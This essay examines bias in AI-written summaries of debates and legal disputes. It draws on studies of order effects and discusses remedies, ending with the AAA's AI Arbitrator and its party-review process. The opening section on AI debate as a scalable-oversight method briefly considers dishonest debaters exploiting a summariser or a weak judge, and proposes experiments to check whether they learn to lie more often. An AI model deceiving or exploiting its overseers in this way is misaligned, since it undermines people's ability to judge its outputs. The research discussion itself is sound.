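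The reply works best when the debaters summarise the arguments themselves. If one side leaves out the point about small children, the other can raise it in the next speech. It works less well when a separate model summarises the transcript after the last speech, because the debaters must then be shown the summary and allowed to respond. Their objections must also reach the judge in full, since a second summary could drop them too. If the judge summarises in its private notes, the debaters can't see the summary, so they can't object to it.

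Even a timely objection helps only if the judge acts on it. Suppose the honest side objects whenever the summary omits its rebuttal, and the judge restores the rebuttal with probability *r*. The chance that the judge takes it into account rises from *k* to:

*k* + (1 − *k*)*r*

With *k* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.8, so accuracy recovers from 70% to 80%, still below the 90% the judge would reach if the rebuttal were always there.

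*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that *r* is close to 1. The researchers examined 12 mistakes that their best judge model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, made on logic problems. Eleven came from the judge's own faulty reasoning, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. In two of 12 other mistakes, on general questions, the judge was inattentive and let the dishonest debater draw it towards only part of the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro is much weaker than current models, and the debaters were objecting to arguments, not summaries. But a judge that ignores correct objections to arguments may well ignore correct objections to summaries too.

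The dishonest side can object too. It might complain that the summary leaves out its senior engineer's approval, which is true but unimportant, or that the summary leaves out a point which that side never made. A judge with access to the transcript can settle the second complaint by looking up one passage. The judge then still checks only what the sides dispute, which is the main attraction of debate. A complaint about emphasis is harder to settle. Irving and colleagues say that challenging a summary works perfectly when the evidence combines in a simple way, such as by addition, but they are unsure whether it works in general. Deciding whether a summary gives a safety warning enough weight may require the same judgement as deciding the debate.

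### Full transcripts against summaries

No published experiment appears to have compared judges' decisions on the same debates between opposing sides when they read full transcripts and when they read summaries. In the closest study, *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had three models work together on mathematics and science questions over five rounds of discussion. In one version, each model received the full record of earlier rounds, and in another, a summary that cut the input text by about 70%.

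The summaries led to slightly better answers in all 12 comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Wu and colleagues suggest that summarizing can remove the repetition and abandoned lines of reasoning that build up in long discussions. However, in at least one comparison, the full transcript was too long for the model to read by the fifth round, so the researchers cut part of it off, which makes the summary's advantage there less surprising. The models also weren't defending opposing sides, so losing one model's point didn't necessarily help anyone, and another model could raise it again.

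Wu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why shortening may do little harm. If each of *K* models receives its own compressed record, and each record keeps the important information with a probability *p* above one half, then most of the records keep it with a probability of at least:

1 − e^(−2*K*(*p* − ½)²)

This approaches 1 as *K* grows. With three records and *p* = 0.8, the formula gives a lower bound of only 42%, although the exact figure is about 90% if the losses are independent. Independence matters because if the same summariser writes every record and tends to drop exceptions, the records will often lose the same point, and adding more of them will help much less.

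*MADRAG* (2026) varied which parts of a debate a judge model read before marking an essay. One model argued for the essay's merits and another criticised it. The judge's marks agreed best with the reference marks when it read a favourable case followed by a targeted rebuttal. Agreement was close to zero when it read only the critic, and adding a second round also reduced it sharply. This supports both worries about transcripts, that a one-sided selection misleads the judge and that too much text confuses it. But the researchers kept or removed whole speeches, so none of the versions was a summary.

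A direct test would be easier to run with debates than with court cases, because researchers can use questions with known answers, such as the programs and puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used. One group of judges would read each debate in full, a second would read a summary, and a third would read the summary with the transcript available for checking. The researchers would also record whether each summary kept the decisive point. If summarising cut accuracy from 90% to 80%, about 200 debates per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and with models as judges that would cost little. Finding out whether debaters learn to exploit a summariser would cost more, because researchers would have to train debaters on verdicts from each version and check whether those trained on summaries begin to lie more often.

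## What reduces side bias?

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, and the most elaborate is to have both parties correct the summary before anyone makes a decision. Researchers have tested several remedies on parliamentary debates, product reviews and interviews, but the case for remedies designed for two opposing parties rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

### Asking for balance

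Telling a model to be balanced could reduce bias from omission, order and wording all at once. In the European Parliament study, Cunningham and colleagues told the models to "give equal attention to all speakers", but this did not significantly change the speaking-order effect in any of the five models.

The instruction made GPT-5's summaries represent everyone less well. On the study's fitted curves, GPT-5's score fell from 0.50 to 0.32 for speakers at the start of a debate, from 0.42 to 0.28 halfway through and from 0.40 to 0.24 at the end. The debates averaged about 25 speeches, so GPT-5 may have obeyed by mentioning each speaker briefly, which would leave little room for anyone's argument. The researchers did not investigate this. With only two parties, equal attention would leave more room for each.

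Alessa and colleagues tested prompt wording by telling three small models to avoid framing bias, preserve the original sentiment and not omit the middle of the text. On product reviews, the share of summaries with a changed tone fell from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3-mini but rose from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. For the other four combinations of model and text, the share changed by 1.3 percentage points or less. A court therefore can't assume that a prompt that helped one model will help another.

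Specific instructions look more promising than general ones. Worked examples helped the models in KEEP-Bench keep conditions attached to claims. In the Swiss study, asking for a summary fit for an impartial judge left gaps. An arbitrator could ask the model to keep every exception and to use the same verbs for both parties' claims. Software can check the verbs by counting them, without anyone having to judge the merits.

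### Fixed budgets

Another way to keep a summary from favouring one part of a text is to reserve space for each part. Alessa and colleagues split each source into thirds, had the model summarise each third separately in about a third of the total length, and joined the results. This method targets omissions caused by where material appears in the source. It was one of 18 remedies they tried, 15 for summaries and three for a fact-checking task.

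The table shows results for Llama 3 8B from the first version of the paper. Lower is better in every column.

| Remedy | Framing changed, reviews | Framing changed, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Warning about bias | 15.2% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Fixed budget for each third | 15.1% | 26.6% | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| Sentences in random order | 21.2% | 27.0% | 11.5% | 8.0% |
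| Negative words made less likely | 13.6% | 24.9% | 18.4% | 18.1% |
| Randomness adjusted after each token | 13.8% | 31.3% | 15.5% | 18.3% |

Fixed budgets appeared to more than double the bias towards the start of the text, but so did almost every other remedy. Across the three models and two kinds of text, the 15 remedies produced 90 primacy scores, and 89 of them were worse than the score with no remedy. The exception was adjusting the randomness for Phi-3-mini on reviews, which lowered the score from 5.4% to 4.2%.

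The comparison with no remedy is suspect, because it would be strange for a warning to triple the problem. In the review summaries, every remedy raised the similarity to each third of the source, perhaps because the summaries were longer. The higher similarity could push more summaries over the primacy score's fixed threshold even if they didn't favour the opening any more than before. For example, Llama 3 8B's review summaries with fixed budgets were on average 0.021 more similar to the first third than to the middle third, compared with 0.018 with no remedy.

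Comparing the remedies with each other may be fairer. Fixed budgets had a lower primacy score than the warning in all six combinations of model and text, which suggests they spread attention more evenly. But they also changed the tone of interviews more often than the warning did in all three models. A model that is given only the middle of an interview may miss the remark at the start that explains its tone.

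Making negative words less likely was the best remedy for framing on reviews, but the improvement amounted to nine reviews in a thousand, and it made results on interviews worse. It would be a poor choice for summarizing a dispute, because the party making a complaint depends on negative words such as "defective", "failed" and "breach". UC San Diego says that none of the 18 remedies worked in all cases and that some made the models less reliable in other ways.

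Equal budgets also depend on the assumption that every part of the source matters equally. The academic who oversaw the paper's peer review rejected that assumption for interviews, arguing that there would be no point in summarising them if it were true. In the warehouse case, dividing the 40-page file into thirds and giving each equal space would give the contractor about three quarters of the summary, whichever submission came first. That would amount to the proportional standard, which favours the party that writes more.

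### Summarising in stages

The remedy with the best evidence against order effects divides the material by speaker and then by theme. Cunningham and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. The model reads one speech at a time and makes notes on the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments for it and any proposal. It adds a headline and two or three quotations.
2. It gathers the positions from all the notes and summarises them together, then does the same for the issues, the arguments and the proposals.
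3. It combines these four theme summaries into one summary of the debate.

In the first step, the model sees only one speech at a time, so no speech can be lost in the middle. The researchers also tested a shorter version that skipped the second step and wrote the summary directly from the notes. The table gives scores from their fitted curves for speakers at the start, halfway point and end of a debate.

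| Model | One pass | Notes only | Notes, then themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

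The full method narrowed the differences between speaking positions in every model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap between the best and worst of the three positions fell from 0.28 to 0.12. Some of the narrowing came from lower scores for early speakers, who lost more in Claude Haiku 4.5 than middle speakers gained. Gemma 3 treated the positions almost equally, but its summaries conveyed little about any speaker.

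Notes alone worked well for GPT-5 but made little difference to the Claude models. With Phi-4 and Gemma 3, they greatly strengthened the preference for late speakers, perhaps because these models still had to read a long list of notes in speaking order. For models other than GPT-5, most of the improvement seems to have come from grouping by theme.

The scoring method may score the staged summaries too highly, because it rebuilds each speaker's case under much the same headings as the notes. This can't fully explain the flatter curves, because the notes-only version used those headings too.

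Staging did not remove the other gaps. The Claude models still gave fuller coverage to left-of-centre parties. Their penalty for languages other than English also remained, and staging clearly reduced it only for one middle group of languages in Haiku's summaries. These results would be expected if staging changes only a text's position in the input, because the same model still writes the notes and can still drop more from one party's speech than from another's.

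Staging can also make summaries worse. Ravaut and colleagues had earlier found that it improved summaries of scientific papers, which have standard sections, but worsened summaries in every other domain they tried. Cunningham and colleagues attribute their success to dividing the debates at meaningful points instead of arbitrary ones. Dividing a legal submission by argument should therefore work better than dividing it by page count. A cut every ten pages could separate the certificate clause from the owner's explanation of why two months of use did not replace the certificate.

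Even with sensible divisions, each stage can lose information. If the notes keep 90% of the qualifiers and the later steps keep 90% of those, 81% reach the final summary. A version for disputes could reduce this loss by adding a separate heading in the notes for conditions and exceptions, though this would need testing.

### Both orders, or each side alone

Since Ma found that summaries moved closer to whichever article came first, an obvious remedy is to summarise a dispute in both orders and merge the results. Ma compared the two orders but didn't merge them, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose, as before, that a side's decisive point appears in 95% of summaries when that side comes first and in 85% when it comes second.

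If the merged summary keeps every point that appears in either version, a point is lost only when both versions drop it. That happens 0.75% of the time if the losses are independent (0.05 × 0.15), and 5% of the time if every point dropped when it comes first is also dropped when it comes second. In both cases, the two sides face the same risk. Keeping only the points that appear in both versions would lower the survival rate to between 81% and 85%, no better than the rate for the side that comes second in a single summary.

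Merging the two versions doesn't remove side bias that appears in both orders. The merged text may also be too long, so a model has to cut it again after reading one version before the other. It might be better to give the arbitrator one version and a list of the points that appear only in the other. The list would be short, and it would show which omissions depended on order or luck.

A simpler approach is to summarise each party's submission in a separate conversation, with the same word limit, and put the summaries side by side. Neither submission can then come first in the model's input or take space from the other's summary, although the arbitrator still has to read one summary first. However, equal space can be unfair to the party with more to say.

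With separate summaries, the model reads only one side at a time and may also repeat that side's claims as facts, as the summaries of one-sided complaints did in the study of American law students. If it does this for both parties, at least both are affected, and readers can see from a heading such as "The contractor's case" that the claims are one party's. But the arbitrator has to match each argument to its reply, and the model has to summarise the response without seeing the claim.

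Dividing the space by issue would avoid some of these difficulties. The warehouse page could cover whether the payment was due, what caused the breakdown and who should bear the cost of the spoiled stock, with 60 words for each party on each issue. That takes 360 of the 400 words. The contractor would gain no extra space by making ten points about workmanship. Whoever chooses the issues could still favour one side, so the parties would ideally agree on the list first.

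### Letting the parties check

Each party can check an AI summary of its own case, because it knows the case well enough to notice a missing point without rereading its submissions. The American Arbitration Association lets parties do this in its AI Arbitrator, which handles two-party, documents-only commercial and construction disputes if both parties agree. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the software summarises the parties' claims, exhibits and legal sources, and the parties can confirm or edit these summaries. It then writes summaries of the whole case, which the parties can comment on.

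The table combines that description with the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026).

| Document | What the parties can do | What the human arbitrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of claims, exhibits and legal sources | Confirm or correct them | Review them after the parties' check |
| Summaries of the case, the positions and the key issues, with a timeline | Comment on them | Review them with the comments |
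| Analysis of the key issues | They don't see it | Give the software feedback on it |
| Draft award | They don't see it | Approve, edit or rewrite any part |
| Final award | Ask for corrections of clerical, typing or calculation errors | Sign it, and later correct only such errors |

Parties often feel that an arbitrator has not understood their evidence or arguments, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the review step is partly a response to this. The step helps most directly with omissions and misstatements. The warehouse owner would see at once that the certificate clause was missing, or that the summary had the word "accepted" where the owner had admitted only to using the system.

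Emphasis is harder to correct, because each party has a reason to ask for more space even if the summary is fair. If both sides object to everything, the arbitrator learns little, and the party that can pay for more objections may gain. Limiting comments to points that are missing or wrong, with a page reference for each, would make them quicker to check. Good advice may also help a party before the review starts. Dechert, another law firm, suggests using clear headings and concise statements of position so that AI can read submissions easily.

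Bias in comparative wording is even harder to challenge. If a summary says that the contractor "explains" and the owner "alleges", each verb is defensible by itself, so the owner has to object to the contrast between them. The owner can notice the contrast in the case-wide summaries, but the rules give neither side a right to answer the other's comments. The contractor could ask to keep "explains" without the owner ever knowing.

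The parties also can't check what happens after their review. Suppose the first summary includes a decisive point 90% of the time, and the party who made it catches 95% of the omissions. If the arbitrator accepts every correction, the corrected summary includes the point 99.5% of the time. But if the software then omits 10% of such points when it analyses the issues and drafts the award, the draft includes the point only about 90% of the time (0.995 × 0.9). The arbitrator can restore it from the parties' comments or the submissions. Otherwise, the party discovers the omission in the final award, when the arbitrator can no longer reconsider the decision.

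The association emphasises that a person decides every case. But under its rules, the parties agree to let the software make "a preliminary decision", and the arbitrator normally has to issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The arbitrator may consider everything in the submissions, but the rules don't require the arbitrator to read any minimum amount of them.

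The American Arbitration Association claims that its AI Arbitrator resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. In October 2025, its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed the same speed range to "early testing", while its current page attributes it to "early results". Neither source gives the number of cases or explains the comparison. Neither figure measures whether the summaries were fair.

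It would be more useful to know how often claimants and respondents correct a summary, how often the arbitrator accepts the correction and how often the correction changes the draft award. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the arbitrator had confirmed or overturned the software's decision. The American Arbitration Association says in *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that it monitors performance continuously, so it may already have some of this information.

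### Going back to the submissions

Party review still depends on an arbitrator who is willing to disagree with the software. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that people tend to accept a machine's recommendations even when they contain errors, and that arbitrators could end up reviewing its output instead of deciding independently. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* adds that the human safeguard works only if arbitrators examine the underlying material, which uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

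An arbitrator can save time by checking selectively. The first check is to open the source for every point the decision depends on. For example, an arbitrator about to rule for the contractor because the owner "accepted" the system would find that the owner had only used it. This check also reveals conditions that the text left out, and it is quick when the text cites the file, as the association says its draft awards do.

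The second check is for omissions, which the arbitrator can't find by opening the summary's citations. Once the arbitrator has a provisional winner, the loser's original submission is the one most worth reading in full. A point missing from the loser's side of the summary could reverse the decision, while one missing from the winner's side would usually only strengthen it, although it could affect the amount awarded. The arbitrator may by then be reading to confirm a conclusion, so it would help to write down beforehand what would change it.

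In the warehouse case, if the owner is losing, the two checks require reading about 15 of the 40 pages, the owner's ten and about five of the contractor's. If the contractor is losing, they require reading its thirty pages and most of the owner's, so they save almost no reading. In that case, the arbitrator could ask the contractor for a one-page list of the points it considers decisive, with page references, and start with any that the summary left out.
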